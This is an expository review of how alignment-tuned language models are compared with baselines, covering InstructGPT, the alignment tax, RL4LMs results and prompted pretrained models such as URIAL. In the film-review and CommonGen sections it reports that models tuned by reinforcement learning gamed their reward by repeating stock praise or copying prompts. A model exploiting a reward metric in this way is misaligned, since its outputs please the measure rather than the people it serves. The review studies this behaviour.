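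Ouyang and colleagues thought their test prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they ran a second test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. They left out the few-shot prefix because these prompts were already in a form that suited the model. The results did not change significantly, though PPO-ptx did slightly worse at larger model sizes.

This makes it unlikely that the prompt format caused most of the lead. But it doesn't show how well GPT-3 would do with the best prompt for each task. Some GPT-3 prompts were as bare as "Name some rare gems", and a developer who depended on GPT-3 would probably revise a prompt until it worked.

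The choice of test prompts also affects the comparison with FLAN and T0. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. FLAN and T0 were trained on public datasets, mostly on tasks that customers requested less often. The SFT model beat FLAN about 70% of the time and T0 about 73% without reinforcement learning, so much of InstructGPT's lead over them probably came from training on more relevant examples.

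InstructGPT might also have learned the tastes of the particular people who trained it. To test this, the researchers hired a second group of labellers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. The researchers also divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 did not depend on a few individuals, but the second group came from the same vendors, so this is weaker evidence about what the public would prefer.

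### Whether the reward model chose fairly

The researchers used InstructGPT's reward model to choose GPT-3's prefix and the final SFT, FLAN and T0 models. This should have helped the baselines somewhat, because the reward model approximates the labellers' preferences, which decided the final results. They also found that its score predicted those preferences better than validation loss did.

However, the researchers selected the final PPO models more reliably, by human ratings. They selected the baselines with a reward model, which estimates human ratings and is wrong nearly a third of the time. Its estimates may be even worse for GPT-3, FLAN and T0, since most of the comparisons in its training data were between answers from OpenAI's own supervised models. The researchers had a good reason not to use the reward model to select the PPO models, because training had already pushed its score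 up and a high score could mean that PPO was exploiting its errors. But labellers could have rated answers produced with the four prefixes with little extra work.

The bias therefore probably favours InstructGPT, though it is unlikely to be large, since choosing among four prefixes leaves limited room for a better choice. The small search is a bigger weakness, because two people spent an hour each on the prompted baseline, while data for the tuned models was collected over months. To match InstructGPT, a better prefix would have to add another 0.90 to GPT-3's strength, slightly more than the winning prefix added.

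### The alignment tax

Training a model to please labellers can make it worse at other things. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax, and warn that a high tax would give people a reason to keep using unaligned models. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the pretrained model and θ_safe is the same model after safety training. A positive number is a loss.

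The table gives results for the 175B models with no examples in the prompt. The DROP and SQuADv2 scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The translation score measures overlap with a human translation, and the HellaSwag score is the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
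| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage, some unanswerable) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

On DROP, PPO-ptx is 12.3 points below GPT-3 but only 0.6 below the SFT model, because nearly all of the loss was already present in the SFT model. On SQuADv2, PPO-ptx is more than four points below GPT-3 but about two points above the SFT model, so the choice of baseline determines whether the result is a loss or a gain. A developer who reported only the comparison with the SFT model would hide most of the performance lost relative to the pretrained model.

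Even then, the size of the alignment tax depends on the prompt. With worked examples, GPT-3 scores 35.3 on DROP and PPO-ptx scores 33.3, so the loss shrinks from 12.3 points to about 2. The tuned model evidently kept most of the ability but needed examples to use it or to give answers in the expected form.

PPO-ptx was the researchers' attempt to reduce the tax. Its training objective adds a term for pretraining text to the reward R, which already includes the KL penalty:

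E[R(x,y)] + γ·E[log π(z)]

Here z is a passage of pretraining text, and γ, set to 27.8, is the weight on the extra term. This term trains the model to keep giving ordinary text a high probability. Adding it recovered much of the lost performance and barely changed labellers' preferences.

Strengthening the KL penalty did not work as well as training on pretraining text. On the 1.3B model, with the pretrained model as the reference, raising the penalty's weight to 100 times its normal value never fully restored scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and it reduced the reward considerably. This may be because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, while pretraining text covers far more of what GPT-3 had learned.

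### Measurements of the tax since 2025

Some later researchers have measured the loss from a model that was already tuned. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Further training for helpfulness raised its alignment score by 3.76 points and lowered its average on five general tests from 76.86 to 71.51. This 5.35-point loss comes only from the extra round, since the baseline already includes any loss from Meta's own tuning. Training on a random subset of the same data raised the alignment score by 3.16 points and lowered the average by only 2.09, so much of the loss was avoidable.

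The loss also varies between models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) increased a setting for alignment strength from 0 to 2. The score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 82.22 to 65.50 for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 57.01 to 54.74 for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose for both.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports an effect of examples similar to the one on DROP, comparing pretrained and instruction-tuned models on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. Without examples, the pretrained models did better in most categories, but eight worked examples largely closed the gap. An evaluator who tested only without examples could wrongly conclude that the instruction-tuned models had lost reasoning ability, when they instead needed examples.

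Average scores can also hide losses, because gains on some questions cancel them out. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it. On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are just lucky guesses that didn't repeat, so they subtracted an estimate of how many to expect:

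F_chance = [(1 − a_pre)/(k − 1)] × (1 − a_post)

Here, a_pre and a_post are the accuracies before and after training, and k is the number of options. The first factor estimates the share of questions that the model originally got right by guessing, and the second is the chance of getting such a question wrong afterwards. Suppose that accuracy on a four-option test rises from 70% to 72%, with 10% of questions newly wrong and 12% newly right. F_chance is (0.30/3) × 0.28, or 2.8%. Subtracting this from the 10% leaves 7.2% of questions as real losses, even though overall accuracy rose.

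Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training, Harmon and colleagues mostly found low to moderate forgetting. When training began from a pretrained model, the models forgot most on questions about culture and general knowledge, but improved at mathematics and logic. Harmon and colleagues think much of the improvement came from the models following instructions better. Some of the apparent forgetting was superficial, as when a model gave a number instead of the letter of the correct option.

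In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved a model's earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning when both did equally well on a new task. They argue that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model in KL divergence, and that this distance determines how much the model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but a correlation of only 0.52 between distance and forgetting.

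InstructGPT does not fit a simple version of this rule well, because plain PPO scored 14 points below the SFT model on SQuADv2. The result does not directly contradict the rule, since PPO added reinforcement learning to imitation, while the later experiments compared them as alternatives.

Ordinary tests do not detect some losses in ability caused by tuning. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 pairs of pretrained and aligned models predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining and other multi-round games. The pretrained model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

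As in the InstructGPT experiments, prompt format might have favoured one side, so the researchers tested both models with plain text and then with the aligned model's chat format. The pretrained models still won by about five to one with each format. But aligned models did better on single-round games, by 4.1 to 1, and on choices between lotteries, by 2.2 to 1. Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment moves predictions towards how people ought to behave, which helps in simple situations and hurts once people start to retaliate or return favours. Most of the aligned models had both supervised and preference training, so the results don't show which stage was responsible.

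*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added alignment data during pretraining, and average scores on general tests fell by 2 to 4 points. Comparing a tuned model with its own pretrained version would miss this loss, because both have learned from the added data. Measuring it requires a second model, pretrained without that data, as the baseline.

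## Seven text generation tasks with and without supervised training first

Ouyang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to models that had already learned to imitate demonstrations, so InstructGPT's results don't show what reinforcement learning can do by itself. Later in 2022, Ramamurthy and colleagues used seven tasks with public data to test reinforcement learning both with and without supervised training first. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training usually raised automatic scores, but reinforcement learning alone beat supervised training on only two tasks.

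The researchers released a software library called RL4LMs and a benchmark called GRUE (General Reinforced-language Understanding Evaluation). They used one small pretrained model per task, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters for film reviews and Google's T5-base with 220 million for everything else. For each task, they compared the zero-shot model, a supervised model, a model tuned by reinforcement learning alone, and a supervised model then tuned by reinforcement learning. The reward was usually an automatic metric, such as ROUGE or a classifier's score, rather than a model of human preferences.

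They ran reinforcement learning with PPO and with their own variant, NLPO (Natural Language Policy Optimization). NLPO restricts sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9. An older copy of the model, refreshed at intervals, determines this set.

### Positive film reviews

The model received up to 64 tokens of a film review and had to continue it positively for 48 more. A classifier trained on labelled reviews supplied the reward, and the supervised model trained only on positive reviews. To measure fluency, the researchers used perplexity:

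perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ)]

Here p is the probability that GPT-2 gives to each of the n tokens. A perplexity of 32 means GPT-2 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 32 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. People also rated 100 continuations from each model, with three raters per continuation.

| Model | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Sentiment, rated by people | Coherence, rated by people |
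|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.489 | 32.2 | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 | 3.43 | 3.51 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.626 | 35.0 | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| PPO without the KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 4.36 | 3.16 |

The model without the KL penalty has the highest sentiment score. Its gain over the zero-shot model is 0.349, about three times PPO's gain of 0.113. It achieved this by writing phrases like "I highly recommend this movie to all!" regardless of the review. The problem shows up as a jump in perplexity and a drop in coherence.

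Changes in fluency and reward have to be measured against the same baseline. Compared with the zero-shot model, PPO gained 0.113 in sentiment, but its perplexity rose by 1.6, so its fluency got worse. Compared with the supervised model, it gained 0.063 in sentiment and its perplexity fell by 1.7, so it improved on both. Combining the sentiment gain from the first comparison with the perplexity change from the second would show the larger sentiment gain alongside better fluency, which neither comparison supports.

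Perplexity is also a slightly unfair measure here, because GPT-2 assigns high probability to text sampled from itself. Some of the increase after tuning may just reflect distance from the pretrained model. The human ratings suggest this for ordinary PPO, whose text was not rated significantly less coherent than the zero-shot model's.

The choice of baseline also matters for the human ratings of sentiment. PPO was significantly better than the zero-shot model, but its lead of 0.15 over the supervised model was not significant (p = 0.59). The paper's summary still lists film reviews among the tasks where people preferred reinforcement learning to supervised training.

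### Labels or demonstrations

Stiennon and colleagues had thought it too expensive to test whether their labelling budget would have been better spent on demonstrations. Ramamurthy and colleagues ran a cheaper version of this test using film reviews. They trained the reward classifier on 2,000 labelled reviews, and PPO then reached a sentiment score of 0.598. Supervised training reached only 0.531 with 1,000 positive reviews and 0.539 with 10,000. With an untrained classifier as the reward, PPO scored 0.492, about the same as the zero-shot model, so the gain depended on the labels.

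This is decent evidence that buying labels was the better choice for this task. But it probably understates what good demonstrations could do, because the test requires a positive continuation even when the review opens negatively, and ordinary positive reviews seldom show how to make that turn. Demonstrations written for this purpose would have been a stronger baseline, but they would have cost more.

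### When the pretrained model is very weak

In CommonGen, the model receives a few words and must write a sensible sentence that uses them all. The zero-shot T5 mostly repeated its prompt and scored 0.016 on ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs. PPO alone scored between 0.065 and 0.117 depending on the reward, and the supervised model scored 0.215. PPO's best score was therefore about seven times the zero-shot baseline's and about half the supervised model's.

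The researchers tried to stop the copying by subtracting 1 from the reward whenever the output repeated phrases from the prompt, but training still went wrong. Given the words apron, cut, hat, kitchen and sausage, the NLPO model wrote "sausage cut hat cut hat cut apron cut hat". Models also copied their input on ToTTo, where the task is to describe highlighted cells in a table.

Ramamurthy and colleagues blame the KL penalty. It helps if the starting model writes reasonable text, but here it pulls the tuned model back towards copying. Written as a ratio, the formula that Ziegler and colleagues give for the optimal model shows how strong this pull is:

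π(good)/π(copy) = [ρ(good)/ρ(copy)] × e^((r_good − r_copy)/β)

Suppose the pretrained model copies its prompt half the time and writes a particular good sentence once in a million attempts. With β at 0.05, the good sentence's reward must exceed the copy's by 0.05 × ln 500,000, or 0.66, for the two to become equally likely. That is most of the range of a metric that runs from 0 to 1. If the reference is instead a supervised model that writes the good sentence ten times as often as the copy, the penalty favours the good sentence from the start.

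Supervised training before PPO fixed the problem. ROUGE-2 rose to between 0.224 and 0.234, and the researchers no longer needed the rule against copying. But this doesn't prove that the KL penalty was to blame, because the supervised model replaced both the reference model and the starting model. Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward if the starting model almost never writes a good sentence. Starting from the supervised model while keeping the pretrained one as the reference would help separate the two explanations.

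The researchers suggest that zero-shot performance predicts whether reinforcement learning needs supervised training first, but the prediction depends on which metric is used. CommonGen also measures coverage, the share of the given words that appear in the output. The zero-shot model scored 91% by copying those words, and the supervised model scored 94%. Coverage alone would therefore suggest that T5 could nearly do the task without supervised training.

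### Whether reinforcement learning was generally better

The paper's abstract says that reinforcement learning techniques are "generally better than supervised methods" at aligning models to human preferences. Its own summary of the results is more mixed:

| Task | Needs supervised training first | RL alone beats supervised: metrics | RL alone beats supervised: people | Both stages beat supervised: metrics | Both stages beat supervised: people |
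|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CommonGen | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| News summaries | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ToTTo | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| English–German translation | No | No | – | Yes | – |
| Questions about stories | Yes | No | – | Yes | – |
| Everyday dialogue | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The claim holds only if "reinforcement learning techniques" means adding reinforcement learning to a supervised model, which improved the automatic scores on six tasks, rather than replacing supervised training. Reinforcement learning alone won on two tasks, but the win on dialogue is doubtful evidence for the method because the researchers attribute it to weak supervised models.

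Translation and news summaries didn't need supervised training first, but reinforcement learning alone still didn't beat supervised training on them. A pretrained model with strong zero-shot performance therefore seems to make reinforcement learning workable, but not necessarily the better choice. This pattern is rough because the table covers only seven tasks.

### News summaries

The paper describes the news summary results in three different ways. The main text says that reinforcement learning "tends to perform better" than supervised training, the table above shows that it does not, and the appendix says the two are on par on several metrics. The detailed scores support the appendix. The PPO rows below are from runs that used METEOR, another measure of overlap with human summaries, as the reward. Factual consistency is an automatic estimate of whether the article supports the summary.

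| Model | ROUGE-1 | METEOR | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.993 |
| Zero-shot | 0.372 | 0.256 | 0.654 |
| Supervised | 0.411 | 0.309 | 0.654 |
| PPO | 0.408 | 0.301 | 0.527 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.426 | 0.316 | 0.726 |

The appendix also describes the models tuned by reinforcement learning as factually consistent, but this is true only of those that had supervised training first. The models tuned by reinforcement learning alone scored from 0.527 to 0.636 on factual consistency, all below the zero-shot baseline.

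The three-sentence rule, which had beaten the tuned GPT-2 in 2019, again makes the gains look less impressive. It beat every trained model on METEOR and factual consistency. Its summaries were about a quarter longer than the supervised model's, which probably raised its METEOR score, and copied sentences are almost certain to agree with their source. The results show how far copying can raise these metrics, but they don't prove that the rule produces better summaries.

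### What people thought

Human ratings mostly matched the metrics on large differences, but less so on small ones. On CommonGen, raters gave PPO alone 2.84 for coherence and the supervised model 4.39. Supervised training followed by PPO scored 4.14, even though it had improved most of the metrics. Given the five words about sausages and hats, the supervised model left out the hat and described a man cutting sausage on an apron. The model with both stages used every word but wrote a worse sentence, "A man cutting sausage from a hat on an apron in the kitchen". Ramamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that models may be exploiting the metrics in ways that only people notice.

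They then trained a reward model on human choices between pairs of CommonGen sentences and combined its score with METEOR. People preferred the resulting model's sentences to those of a model tuned on METEOR alone in about 54% of comparisons (682 to 587). But the METEOR-tuned model is a weak baseline, because raters had put supervised training followed by NLPO slightly below supervised training alone. A narrow win over a model of that kind doesn't show an improvement over the supervised model.

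For news summaries, the supervised model scored 4.25 for coherence and 3.99 for quality. Adding PPO gave 4.21 and 3.97, and adding NLPO gave 4.30 and 3.98. It's hard to see a real human preference for the extra RL stage in these numbers, despite the "yes" in the summary table. Raters also didn't have to read the whole article, so they could easily have missed the improvement in factual consistency.

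The significance tests don't settle these close cases. Agreement between raters was low, and some p-values look wrong. Each film-review model had 300 ratings, so a larger difference should have a smaller p-value, but the paper gives 0.001 for a sentiment difference of 0.06 and 0.59 for one of 0.15.

### What later work found

Later projects with newer models have often had the same trouble when they skipped supervised training, and one explanation they give is that the model rarely earns any reward. Several use GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. If every answer fails, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that group. With eight answers per prompt and a success rate of 0.1%, only 0.8% of groups contain a success. If supervised training raises the success rate to 20%, 83% of groups contain one.

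*Cell-o1* (2025), which trains a model on single-cell biology puzzles, reports that reinforcement learning from a purely pretrained model made no meaningful progress because badly formatted answers and wrong labels kept earning zero or negative rewards. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), which studies hateful and propagandistic memes, likewise reports limited benefits when a model has to learn the output format and the task together. In *Reason-to-Recommend* (2025), a recommendation model without supervised training still learned, but more slowly than the version that had it, and it never caught up.

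Supervised training doesn't always raise the final score. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) found that search agents reached similar accuracy with and without it, but runs without it occasionally collapsed and produced garbled commands that the search system couldn't execute. A comparison based on one run of each kind could therefore make supervised training look either essential or useless, depending on whether the run without it collapsed.

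Researchers are still divided on whether to use supervised training first. According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of systems that search and reason over many steps, half of the papers it lists skip supervised training for simplicity, while the rest use it and report steadier and faster learning. In one of them, on a web agent called WebSailor, supervised training led to a much higher final score on complex tasks where early rewards were extremely rare. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls supervised training essential when a model doesn't know the task or can't produce enough good answers, but warns that it may generalise less well than reinforcement learning. Pretrained models that already solve some of the problems, as is common in mathematics, need supervised training less.

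Reinforcement learning may need only a little supervised training first. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that relatively few examples, some of them written by a language model, were enough for tasks on electronic health records. But a model given only this much supervised training is a weak baseline by design, so a large gain over it should be expected.

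The supervised model with the best score is not necessarily the best starting point for reinforcement learning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested a gentler form of supervised training that leaves the model's probabilities spread over more possible answers. Reinforcement learning from this model started slowly but eventually overtook the run that began from a standard supervised model. Choosing a starting model by score alone could therefore result in a weaker final model, even though the baseline is stronger.

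## How far a prompted pretrained model can replace tuning

An hour's work on a prompt closed roughly half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Other researchers have put more effort into prompts to find out whether tuning is needed at all. With their prompts, some pretrained models from 2023 answered single questions about as well as the tuned versions. Prompted models did worse on follow-up questions and in comparisons with newer tuned models. The comparison has also become harder to interpret because recent pretraining data include text that developers used to save for tuning.

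### Fourteen invented conversations

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a prompt as a baseline for alignment methods that need more resources in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Two of these Anthropic researchers wrote 14 conversations, totaling about 4,600 words, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They wrote them before they had any tests to tailor them to. The conversations were placed before the user's message, and the model responded in the same manner.

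The models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The researchers wrote about 200 pairs of answers, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behaviour, and checked whether a model favoured the better answer. Longer answers have lower probabilities, so they scored each answer a to a question q as

I(a,q) = log[P(a|q)/P(a)]

This ratio measures how much more likely the answer becomes when the prompt includes the question. If the probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, the ratio is 100, however long the answer is.

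Larger models scored higher even without the prompt. The prompt raised scores and made them rise faster with model size. It also improved scores on the harm questions, although none of its 14 conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request. The models did best on honesty, which the researchers found ironic because the same models made things up in conversation, but it is evidently easier to pick the more honest of two answers than to write an honest one.

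The prompt also made small models worse at writing Python code but improved the two largest. It reduced toxicity more in larger models when they continued toxic text. An evaluator who tried this baseline only on small models would have concluded that prompting does little to improve alignment and greatly reduces capability.

Contractors made about 6,000 comparisons between models, but none involved a model tuned by reinforcement learning or a bare pretrained model, which would rarely have kept to the dialogue format. The closest substitute for the bare model was one prompted with a single example conversation, which did slightly worse than the model prompted with all 14. The ratings therefore show the effect of adding more conversations to the prompt, but not the effect of prompting itself.

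A 4,600-word prompt takes up context and adds computation to every answer. Askell and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the model to act as if the prompt were present, a method they called context distillation. The training minimises

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the copy. The original model is given the prompt followed by the text. The copy is given only the text and is trained to produce the same probabilities.

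Distilling a prompt into a model differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. If the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, the original model predicts 64 next, and a distilled copy learns to begin at 64 without the prompt. A model fine-tuned on the list learns to predict lists of numbers, but is not trained to start at 64.

Distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many tests, though contractors preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. A distilled model is hard to classify as a baseline because its weights have changed, but it has learned only to reproduce what the original model does with a prompt. A gain over it is therefore closer to a gain over a prompted model than to a gain over an SFT model.

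### Three examples in the right style

Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 in both pretrained and tuned versions, so outsiders could compare a prompted pretrained model with the developer's own tuned one. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, gave the pretrained 13B model about nine worked examples per question, chosen from a pool of 9,716 for their similarity to the question. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, 78.4% of the time. That rate was 11.4% for the pretrained model without examples and 84.1% for the tuned 13B version.

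Using a weaker opponent made the prompted model look closer to the tuned one than it was. Against text-davinci-003, the prompted model's combined rate of wins and draws was only 1.3 points below the tuned model's, but against the much stronger ChatGPT it was 20 points below. The example answers also came from GPT-3.5, a tuned model, so this "untuned" baseline benefited indirectly from OpenAI's tuning.

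Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used the same three examples for every question. Their prompt, URIAL, is 1,011 tokens long and begins with general instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, adapted from those for Llama-2-chat. The example answers imitate ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it suits the question, and a summary. One example responds to a question about torturing a friend who stole money, so URIAL, unlike Anthropic's prompt, demonstrates how to handle a harmful request.

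The researchers tested it on 1,000 instructions from nine existing datasets. GPT-4 rated answers to 800 ordinary instructions for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, each on a scale from 1 to 5. ChatGPT used the same scale to rate the safety of answers to the other 200 instructions, which were harmful. The table shows the average of the six ratings.

| Model | Pretrained, simple template | Pretrained, URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
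|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Mistral's tuned version had only supervised training, so URIAL's win over it doesn't show how prompting compares with reinforcement learning. The tuned Llama models had RLHF, and URIAL beat the 70B model by 0.07 points and lost to the smaller one by 0.14. Both 70B scores are so near the top of the scale that the ratings may not separate the models well.

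Safety accounts for about two fifths of the larger Llama model's improvement over the simple template, since its safety rating rose from 1.50 to 4.96. GPT-4 may also have rewarded a style copied from its own family of models. People's choices between pairs of answers agreed with the automatic judgments 87.8% of the time, so the higher ratings don't only reflect GPT-4's own bias, although people may also like tidy lists.

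### Whether tuning mostly changes style

Lin and colleagues also compared the models token by token. The tuned model wrote an answer, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the pretrained model the same question and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. For Llama-2-7b, that token ranked first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the remaining tokens were words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while the models agreed on most of the factual content. The differences were largest near the start of the answer.

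The paper presents this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which format to use when interacting with people.

The percentages overstate how far prompting can replace tuning. The pretrained model predicted each token from the text the tuned model had already written, and continuing a good answer is much easier than starting one. Tokens also differ in importance. In a 200-token answer, 92.2% agreement leaves about 16 tokens on which the models clearly diverge, and a single one, such as "cannot", may turn a harmful answer into a refusal.

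Later work suggests that the hypothesis fits some behaviours better than others. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that adding only the shallow part of what alignment teaches was enough to make a pretrained model safe and less toxic, but a gap remained on school mathematics and TruthfulQA. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) rejects the hypothesis, arguing that tuning now changes behaviour as well as style, for instance by producing long chains of reasoning.

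Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "abilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min{len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ}

T is a task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights, and P_θ is a program that can use those weights. C is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of weight changes, so different kinds of adaptation can be compared in bits. Nobody can compute the minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs that reached the target and used their lengths as upper bounds on C.

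The pretrained SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 models could reach strong scores on mathematics, translation and instruction following, but the best scores typically required programs of megabytes or gigabytes. The developers' tuning made the same scores much easier to reach, often shortening the programs needed by several orders of magnitude. Failing to elicit an ability with a 1,000-token prompt therefore doesn't prove that tuning created it, but someone who needs a gigabyte of changes to bring it out can't reasonably call the result a prompted baseline.

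### Follow-up questions and newer models

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores the answers to a question and a follow-up from 1 to 10. All nine pretrained models tested had lower average scores than their official tuned versions. Five of the nine pairs show why this result differs from that of Lin and colleagues.

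| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Lin and colleagues had tested the first two models, and on the first answer URIAL beats the tuned versions here as well, but it loses on the follow-ups. Only 8% of the earlier test came from MT-Bench, and its main results are broken down by qualities such as clarity and depth rather than by first answers and follow-ups, so a weakness in conversation could easily go unnoticed.

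With the newer models, URIAL scores below tuning on the first answer too. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the 70B model's first-answer score rose by 0.10 points with prompting and by 1.59 with tuning. This is evidence against Lin and colleagues' suggestion that tuning matters less when the pretrained model is strong. URIAL may have matched the tuned models of 2023 partly because their tuning still had much room for improvement.

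Some of the weakness on follow-ups came from the prompt, since all three URIAL examples contain only one question. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two questions each, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, though the tuned version still scored 7.73. They also searched 100 candidates for extra examples, and adding the best three raised the same model's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.81, against 8.27 for the tuned version. That gain is probably inflated, because they picked the examples by their effect on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test, the added examples raised the score only from 7.28% to 8.19%.

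Sampling settings mattered more than Lin and colleagues' discussion suggests. URIAL always picks the most likely token and penalizes repetition. With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first answer, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt. The tuned model scored about the same across the settings tested. Comparing each model at its best settings therefore misses one practical benefit of tuning, which is that users don't have to find those settings.

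Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning with the same examples. With 3 to 30 examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave better first answers when the examples were in the prompt. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompted result. But fine-tuning was better for follow-ups, even though the training examples had none. If a team has a few dozen good examples and its users ask one question at a time, fine-tuning could well fail to beat a prompted baseline.

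### What a wrong answer from a pretrained model means

A pretrained model may score low because it can't do the task or because it wasn't doing the task. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators routinely ignore the second possibility. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting plausible text, which can include mistakes, as when a textbook presents a wrong answer and then explains the error. If a model continues a multiple-choice question with "C" and would have gone on to explain why C is wrong, a program that scores only the first letter will count the response as a failure.

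They illustrated the problem with 13 pretrained models of up to 32 billion parameters. One set of 7,600 prompts had the form "if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner; Ann had lunch; therefore". A second set replaced the middle statement with "Sam made dinner", from which nothing follows about Ann. Most models usually completed both kinds of prompt by stating the half of the first sentence that hadn't been repeated. That conclusion is valid in the first set but not in the second.

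Chan and colleagues conclude that the valid answers weren't evidence of logical reasoning and that the invalid ones weren't reasoning errors. By this argument, both good and bad scores are weaker evidence of how well a model reasons. They didn't test any tuned models on these prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that tuning would fix the pattern.

The argument matters for alignment gains because tuning teaches a model to attempt the task, and some of the improvement over a bare pretrained model comes from that alone, even if the tuned model is no better at the task itself. Chan and colleagues accept that steering a pretrained model towards following instructions can reduce the problem. They are less confident about worked examples, since a model may copy the examples' format or their proportions of different answers.

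*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* gave pretrained models a more favourable test by comparing eight of them with their tuned versions on pass@20, the chance that at least one of 20 answers is correct. On GSM8K without examples, the pretrained Llama3-70B beat the tuned version by 32.67 percentage points. With eight examples, its lead shrank to about 4 points (95.4% against 91.5%). The pretrained models' lead on MedCalc without examples, mentioned earlier, held in six of the eight pairs.

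These leads are hard to attribute to the weights, because the two groups sampled their answers differently. The pretrained models branched over the most likely first tokens and then took the most likely token at each step, while the tuned models used ordinary random sampling. Since the first few tokens can determine how an answer goes, forcing 20 attempts to start differently may be a large advantage. The paper leaves testing the tuned models with the same branching method to future work. The MedCalc table may also contain an error, since two pretrained models with 3 billion parameters have identical scores in six of its seven categories.

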